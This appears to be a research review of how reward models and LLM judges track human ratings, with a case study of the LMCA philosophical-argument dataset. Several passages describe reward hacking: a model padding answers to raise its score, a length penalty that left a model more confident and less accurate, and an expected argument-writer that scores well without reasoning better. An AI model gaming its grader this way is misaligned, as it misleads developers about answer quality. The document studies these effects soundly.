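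Adding models helps only to the extent that their errors differ. On linguistic acceptability, a panel of all five models correlated at about 0.38 with the average of two people's ratings, compared with 0.43 for a third person. Mukherjee and colleagues project that no panel of these models, however large, would match one person on this criterion or on hallucinations. They assume that each added model's gain is a fixed fraction of the previous one. Under the Spearman–Brown formula, the gains shrink more slowly, and an unlimited panel would do about as well as one person or slightly better, though matching one person is a low standard.

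The study does not identify what the models were responding to, so the shared preference could be for length, style or something harder to name. It also had only one criterion with checkable answers. On a second dataset of health advice, the models' choices agreed with each other far more than with people's. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.445 among the models and 0.128 between models and people. But the human labels were pooled without identifying individual raters, so the study cannot show how much of the gap came from noise in those labels.

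### Length and style in reward models

Developers have known for years that reward models can favour long answers, and many now train them not to. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models by rewriting answers to school mathematics problems. Each problem had an incorrect answer of about 184 words, a correct answer of about 171 words and a padded version of the correct answer of about 477 words. A reward model that ignored length would prefer the correct answer to the incorrect one equally often, whether or not the correct answer was padded.

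An older model based on DeBERTa did no better than chance with the ordinary answers but usually scored the padded correct answer higher than the incorrect one. Several newer models, by contrast, ranked the correct answer first less often when it was padded. One of them, Skywork-Llama-8B, still gave higher scores to longer answers in RewardBench 2, with a rank correlation of 0.267. The longer answers there may have been better. Scores can therefore rise with length across a set of answers even when adding words to an answer lowers its score.

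A model that pads an answer may introduce a mistake or bury the reasoning, so rewrites do not always keep the content the same. The test is also unusually easy to interpret in mathematics, because a correct answer stays correct at any length. For an essay or a piece of advice, people would need to rate the rewritten versions too.

Other evidence suggests that length plays a modest part in some reward models' scores. *PIKA* (2025) examined five answers to each of 5,000 prompts and found a correlation of 0.31 between length and reward, so length explained about 10% of the variance. The chosen answers were only 7.5% longer on average than the rejected ones. The longest answer won on 30.8% of prompts, which is more than the 20% expected by chance but still supports the paper's conclusion that length is not the dominant factor.

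Style is harder to measure. Fein and colleagues estimated how typical each of 4,800 answers was of a particular language model's writing, compared with nine others, and correlated this with the rewards. The squared correlations averaged about 1% and reached 4–16% for individual language models. Fein and colleagues interpret this as a bias towards or against familiar styles, but some language models also write better answers than others, and those differences in quality would contribute to the correlations.

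#### Corrections that go too far

Correcting a bias can create the reverse bias. *Patterning in Practice* tests a method that changes how much weight each training pair gets. To check whether the method was only counteracting length bias, the researchers compared it with a version that set the weights from word counts alone. That version's accuracy rose by 30 points to 72.0% on the benchmark's hard pairs but fell by 41 points to 46.3% on its easy pairs, slightly worse than guessing. The researchers had not tuned the strength of the length correction, so a milder one might do better.

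A correction can also work across prompts but fail within them. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) retested a published method that adjusts rewards for length. Across all answers to a set of open-ended prompts, the method cut the average absolute correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But among answers to the same prompt, it left all four newer reward models with negative correlations, three of them stronger than before the correction. With those three models, a developer choosing the best of several answers to one prompt would therefore have had less length bias without the correction.

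### Why selection and training can break the correlation

A correlation describes the set of answers researchers measured it on, and selecting answers by a grader's scores changes that set. Suppose scores and quality follow bell curves with a correlation of 0.8, and a developer keeps the top 10% of answers by score. The average quality of those answers is about 1.4 standard deviations above the overall average. But their scores vary less than those of the full set, and this range restriction lowers r² from 0.64 to 0.23, so the grader is much less useful for choosing between them.

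Training a model on the scores can do more damage, because the model starts to write different answers. If the grader counts words, the model can raise its score by padding every answer. Once it pads good and bad answers alike, length no longer indicates quality, and the r² of 0.64 can fall to zero. Researchers can't predict this drop from human ratings collected before training.

One possible solution is to subtract a penalty for length. Lamparth and colleagues tested this while training a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, with a reward model. They ran the training four times at each of three penalty strengths.

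| | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length of answers, in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average confidence the model stated | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a correct answer came with more confidence than a wrong one | 72% | 65% |
| Accuracy on open-ended factual questions | 56% | 41% |

The answers became shorter, as intended, but also more confident and less accurate. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, so a test with only those questions would have missed the problem. Training without the penalty left confidence and factual accuracy at their original levels, which suggests the penalty caused the change. Hedging makes answers longer, and reward models already tend to score it lower. In tests by Fein and colleagues, starting a correct answer with "I'm not entirely sure" reduced the reward models' accuracy by an average of 22.6%. The penalty experiment used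 one small model and one reward model, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere.

Lamparth and colleagues also prove that no test on a fixed set of answers can rule out this kind of failure. They construct four cases with the same grader, correction and test answers, whose true quality is known exactly. The cases differ only in the model that developers start training from. The correction improves the trained model's answers in the first case, improves them but introduces a new bias in the second, replaces one bias with another without any improvement in the third, and makes the answers worse in the fourth. Every statistic on the test answers, including r² with perfect ratings, is identical in all four cases.

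Developers can distinguish these outcomes by measuring the quality of the trained model's answers, along with other features that may have changed, such as confidence and flattery. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published works on correcting such biases and found none that reported all the necessary measurements.

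## A case in full: expert ratings of philosophical arguments

Expert ratings are often the only standard for testing an automated grader of philosophical arguments, because researchers can't check an argument about free will against later events as they can a forecast. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) collected such ratings in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, for what is now called the Language Model Conceptual Argumentation dataset (LMCA). Their premise is that people can often agree on how much an objection weakens an argument even when they disagree about the conclusion.

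### Critiques and ratings

Each item is a critique of a position, which is a text on a subject such as ethics, decision theory, politics or AI safety. Raters score the critique from 0 to 1 on seven dimensions. Centrality is how much the position depends on the claims the critique attacks, and strength is how far the critique refutes them. Correctness is the share of the critique's statements that are true. The other dimensions are clarity, irrelevant content, focus on a single issue, and overall quality. Rating a critique of a short position usually takes 5–15 minutes.

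One position is an argument meant to derive an "ought" from an "is": Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline, all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, and therefore Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". Three raters gave this critique overall scores of 0.00, 0.00 and 0.05, since the premise only reports what someone believes, but Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9. Another critique is that the "ought" is hidden in the second premise, and the same raters scored that critique between 0.95 and 1.00.

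*Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) describes a later, larger version of the dataset that uses a different score.

| | Paper, September 2025 | Later version, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Positions | 442 | 560 |
| Critiques | 951 | 1,461 |
| Ratings | 1,458 | 2,140 |
| Critiques that Emery Cooper did not rate | 5 | 16 |
| Main score | Ranking error and custom loss | Correlation × 100 |

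### Why the authors avoided squared error

In the 2025 data, only a few leading models predicted the overall score with less squared error than always guessing the average, which was slightly above 0.3. Most models therefore had a raw R² of zero or less, which can happen even when a grader ranks the arguments well.

Cooper and colleagues give two reasons for not using squared error. One is that it rewards cautious scores. Suppose people rate half the critiques 0 and half 1, and a model is right about 80% of them. If the model scores every critique 0 or 1, its mean squared error is 0.20. If it gives 0.17 instead of 0 and 0.83 instead of 1, the error drops to 0.16, even though it is no better at telling the two groups apart.

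The other reason is that squared error depends heavily on the average rating a model expects. A model might expect critiques to average 0.6 when people's ratings average 0.3. Ratings between 0 and 1 that average 0.3 have a variance of at most 0.21, so this offset alone lowers raw R² by at least 0.09/0.21 = 0.43. Cooper and colleagues do not consider guessing the average well a skill worth measuring.

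### Weighted pairwise ranking error

Their main alternative compares critiques of the same position. Let $H_i$ and $H_j$ be the human overall ratings of two critiques, with $H_i>H_j$, and let $G_i$ and $G_j$ be the model's ratings. The loss for the pair is

$$\text{loss}=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } G_i>G_j\\ (H_i-H_j)/2 & \text{if } G_i=G_j\\ H_i-H_j & \text{if } G_i<G_j.\end{cases}$$

Suppose the human ratings are 0.45 and 0.43. A model that rates the second critique higher loses 0.02, and one that gives both critiques the same score loses 0.01. A model that rated the bad Aunt Dahlia critique above the good one would lose 1.00 on Cooper's ratings. Small differences between human ratings therefore have little effect on how much a model loses, which is sensible because they may be noise.

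The weighted pairwise ranking error averages the loss over the pairs for each position, then over positions. Random scores had an error of 0.173. Since they reverse half of all pairs, the average gap between two human ratings must have been about 0.35. GPT-5, the best model in the paper, had an error of 0.080, so it got about 23% of the comparisons wrong when each is weighted by the gap between its two human ratings.

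This measure does not account for absolute quality and uses only positions with at least two critiques. Cooper and colleagues therefore also use a custom loss, a weighted average of absolute errors with half the weight on the overall rating and the rest on the other dimensions. Centrality and strength enter only as their product, because raters often cannot say whether a critique attacks a central claim weakly or a minor one strongly. If the human clarity rating is below 0.5, only clarity and the overall rating count toward the loss.

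| | Ranking error | Custom loss |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.080 ± 0.016 | 0.211 ± 0.009 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.090 ± 0.017 | 0.222 ± 0.010 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.118 ± 0.018 | 0.375 ± 0.016 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.143 ± 0.022 | 0.318 ± 0.013 |
| Random scores | 0.173 ± 0.016 | not reported |

Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower ranking error than its predecessor but a higher custom loss. Poor calibration could produce that pattern, since a constant offset raises the custom loss but not the ranking error.

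A model's loss also depends on the prompt. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) applied the custom loss to 747 human-written LMCA critiques. The prompt behind the published results was not available, so the researchers wrote their own and compared models only with each other, not with the published losses.

### The 52-critique test

To measure how well people do on the same task, Cooper and colleagues chose 52 critiques at random, covering 19 positions. Emery Cooper, Caspar Oesterheld, Chi Nguyen and Alexander Kastner rated all 52. Lukas Gloor rated the first 43 and Lukas Finnveden the first 23. Nobody saw anyone else's ratings at this stage. Cooper did not know which critiques belonged to the test, but the others usually did.

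The raters then discussed and revised their ratings in two meetings totaling seven to eight hours, and also in writing. They were supposed to change a rating only because of the arguments, not because other people disagreed. The table shows the distance from the average final rating, measured by the custom loss.

| | All 52 critiques | The 23 that everyone rated |
|---|---|---|
| People's initial ratings | 0.081 to 0.127 (± up to 0.028) | 0.064 to 0.149 (± up to 0.073) |
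| People's final ratings | 0.058 to 0.069 (± up to 0.012) | 0.044 to 0.065 (± up to 0.017) |
| GPT-5 | 0.169 ± 0.031 | 0.153 ± 0.036 |

GPT-5's ratings were further from the final average than any person's, including the ratings people gave before discussion. On the 23 critiques, though, the furthest person's initial distance was 0.149, almost the same as GPT-5's.

#### Each person's rating is in the average

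The final average includes each rater's own revised rating, which pulls the average towards that rater. With $n$ raters, a rater's final distance from the average is $(n-1)/n$ times their distance from the average of the others. This is exact for a single dimension and approximate for the custom loss. With four to six raters per critique, the published distances for final ratings are about 80% of what a leave-one-rater-out comparison would give. That comparison would raise the range from 0.058–0.069 to roughly 0.072–0.086.

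For initial ratings, the correction is largest for people who kept their ratings unchanged and smaller for those who moved towards the group. The largest initial distance on all 52 critiques would become at most about 0.158, slightly below GPT-5's 0.169. On the 23 critiques, it could rise to 0.179, above GPT-5's 0.153. GPT-5's figures need no correction because the average did not include its ratings.

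#### Discussion produces agreement

The final ratings agree closely partly because the raters spent hours reconciling them. Suppose two people rate a critique 0.2 and 0.6, discuss it and both settle on 0.5. Both ratings now match the final average exactly, but another pair might have settled on 0.3.

Some of the revisions corrected mistakes. Large disagreements about correctness often arose because someone had misjudged what proportion of the claims were true. The raters usually settled these easily, but found differences of interpretation harder to resolve. Most large disagreements shrank to 0.3 or less, but three remained large. One was about a critique of the view that lack of money does not reduce a person's freedom. The critique relies on an intuition about two people without legs, one born that way and one whose legs the government removed. Cooper gave it 0.35 overall, while Kastner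 and Nguyen gave it 0.70 and Oesterheld 0.78.

#### Rechecking beside model judgements

Before the discussion, Cooper rechecked most of her test ratings with the judgements of the best language models available to her. Her distance from the final average fell from 0.123 to 0.077. She felt that the models' judgements helped little beyond what checking again did, but no one tested this separately. Some of the fall also comes from including her final ratings in the average.

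Elsewhere in the dataset, Cooper checked the ratings on which she disagreed most with the strongest models. This probably improved the ratings, but she would mainly find mistakes that separated her from the models. If she and a model both missed the same flaw, their ratings would agree, and nothing would prompt her to look again. Her corrections therefore raise the models' agreement with her even if the models have not improved.

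### One main rater

The paper scores models against Cooper's ratings, and she rated 946 of the 951 critiques. A model that gave the critique about freedom 0.70 would match two of the other raters exactly and still lose 0.35 points against her. The best human comparison is therefore how well the other raters predict Cooper. This table uses the custom loss against her first ratings, so neither discussion nor rechecking had changed the target:

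| Other rater | Critiques | Rater's loss | GPT-5's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oesterheld | 209 | 0.139 ± 0.016 | 0.208 ± 0.018 |
| Kastner | 127 | 0.159 ± 0.023 | 0.204 ± 0.033 |
| Nguyen | 103 | 0.151 ± 0.024 | 0.211 ± 0.026 |

All three predicted Cooper's ratings better than GPT-5 did, and two of the gaps are clearly larger than the margins of error. This is stronger evidence than the 52-critique test because it uses more critiques and the target doesn't include any predictor's own ratings.

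It may still overstate the difference in judgement. The raters worked together and had discussed other critiques, so they probably shared a sense of what deserves a 0.3. The custom loss penalises a model that uses the scale differently, even if it ranks critiques equally well. The ranking error avoids that problem, but Cooper and colleagues report human ranking errors only for the 52 critiques. The initial human ratings of those critiques had errors of 0.007 to 0.024, compared with 0.068 ± 0.07 for GPT-5. The GPT-5 interval includes zero, so this result doesn't establish that people ranked the critiques better.

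### Source and style

Language models wrote 478 of the 951 critiques, and these were disproportionately weak. Long critiques by the researchers were almost always strong and had a recognisable style. Cooper and colleagues suspect that a grader could do well by detecting such differences without assessing the arguments.

Suppose human-written critiques average 0.45, model-written ones average 0.15, and the standard deviation of all ratings is 0.30. If each source supplies half the critiques, a program that detected only the source would explain 0.15²/0.30² = 25% of the variance. Comparing critiques of the same position would not remove the effect of source, because one position can have critiques from both sources. Researchers could report the score of a source-only baseline, or the partial R² with source held constant.

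The raters may have responded to style as well. Except in some early ratings, the rating screen hid the source of each critique, but raters could often tell when a language model had written one. If they marked such critiques down for their style, a grader that did the same would explain more of the variance in their ratings.

The selection of critiques also made the task harder for the models. The researchers generated many critiques with language models, then added to the dataset some on which their best automated judges disagreed and some that the judges had rated highly, including ones that turned out to be bad. The dataset therefore contains more critiques that such judges misrate than an ordinary sample would.

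### The later ceiling and the latest scores

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, defines the later version's LMCA score as 100 times the Pearson correlation between a model's overall ratings and the experts' average overall ratings. Unlike the ranking error, this score pools critiques of different positions, so a model also scores higher if it can identify which positions are easy to attack.

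The estimated ceiling is a correlation of about 0.85. Squaring it gives 0.72, so even an ideal grader would explain about 72% of the variance in the ratings. A model with a score of 60 would explain 36%, or half of the explainable variance.

The ceiling is uncertain because it comes from only about 50 critiques of a few shared positions, rated by four to six people. It also applies to a grader that predicts the experts' average opinion. But with only 2,140 ratings for 1,461 critiques, at least 782 critiques must have a single rating, nearly always Cooper's. A model that learned her particular views could in principle exceed 85.

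The latest published figures are for the Conceptual Reasoning Index, which gives LMCA a weight of 60% and a test of logical consistency and a set of decision theory questions 20% each. On August 10, 2026, Claude Opus 5 had the highest index score, 73.6 ± 2.1, against an estimated ceiling of about 91. Cooper and colleagues say that the best LMCA scores are also well below the LMCA ceiling. Even if Opus 5 had scored 100 on both other tests, it would have needed about 56 on LMCA to reach 73.6. Its r² with the expert ratings was therefore at least about 0.31, or 43% of the explainable variance. Cooper and colleagues loosely expect LMCA scores to start levelling off around August 2027, and an error in the ceiling will matter more by then.

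### A judge trained on the ratings

The 2026 project *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* trained a language model, Qwen 3.6-27B, to reproduce the expert ratings. The model reads a position and a critique and assigns a probability to each digit from 0 to 9. Its score is the probability-weighted average of the digits. The project split the critiques into training and test sets in five different ways. Training reduced the ranking error on all five test sets and closed about half the gap to Claude Opus 4.8.

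Most of the gain came from scoring bad critiques better. On one test set, the expert had rated 100 critiques at 0.1 or lower. Before training, the model gave 0.9 or more to 29% of the 58 written by language models and 10% of the 42 written by people. After training, it gave none of the 100 a score that high.

The untrained model may have scored critiques highly for fluent, confident writing rather than good reasoning. The researchers also suggest that, because judge models helped select the model-written critiques, the dataset favours ones that such judges overrate. They consider this selection fairly weak, since nobody chose critiques to fool this particular model.

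#### Rewrites and translations

When the researchers tested the model on reworded critiques, it kept its advantage over the untrained version. Rewording should have removed that advantage if training had only taught the model to recognise the style of bad critiques. The researchers conclude that it had not simply memorised the original wording.

They also acknowledge that it could rely on superficial cues that survive rewording. For example, a critique that makes a vague general complaint still does so in other words. Another reason for caution is that rewording hardly changed the untrained model's scores either. If style had caused that model to overrate bad critiques, and the rewrites had removed the style, its scores should have fallen. Either style was not the main cause of the overrating, or the rewrites left the relevant features in place, and the test can't show which.

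Mandarin translations change the surface much more. On two of the five test sets, the trained model did worse than the untrained one on translated critiques. The researchers suspect that they had stopped training too early, and they ran one of the five divisions for longer:

| Ranking error | Untrained | 3 passes through the data | 12 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.1106 | 0.0758 | 0.0532 |
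| Mandarin | 0.0980 | 0.0835 | 0.0547 |

With 12 passes, the gain carried over to Mandarin almost completely. The model is therefore unlikely to depend on particular English phrases, but it could still depend on a critique's structure, number of points or relative length, which translation preserves. The researchers have not yet used the judge to train a model that writes arguments. They expect such a model to find ways of scoring well without reasoning better.

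### What more ratings could show

The evidence supports the claims that language models can predict a substantial part of how these experts, mainly Cooper, rate critiques like those in the dataset, and that GPT-5 predicted Cooper's scores less well than her colleagues did in 2025. Extending either claim to philosophical judgement in general would require other raters, and Cooper and colleagues say that different raters might have changed their results.

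A second panel could rate a few hundred randomly chosen critiques without discussion and without seeing any model's judgement. Philosophers from outside the group would be especially useful, because the present raters may share assumptions that can't be detected from their agreement. If the two panels then held separate discussions, the difference between their final average ratings would show how much of the agreement depends on who is on the panel.

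Repeat ratings would help separate Cooper's settled views from noise. According to the release note *Conceptual reasoning dataset v0.1 available*, the dataset already contains some critiques that the same person rated more than once without discussion in between. Large disagreements with language models prompted some of these repeats, so researchers would need new repeat ratings of randomly chosen critiques.

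Only a small minority of the items in the first version, released in 2025, concerned AI safety or decision theory, the areas the group cared about most. Anyone planning to use a grader in those areas would need its results on those items alone, preferably on positions that have both strong and weak critiques from the same source.
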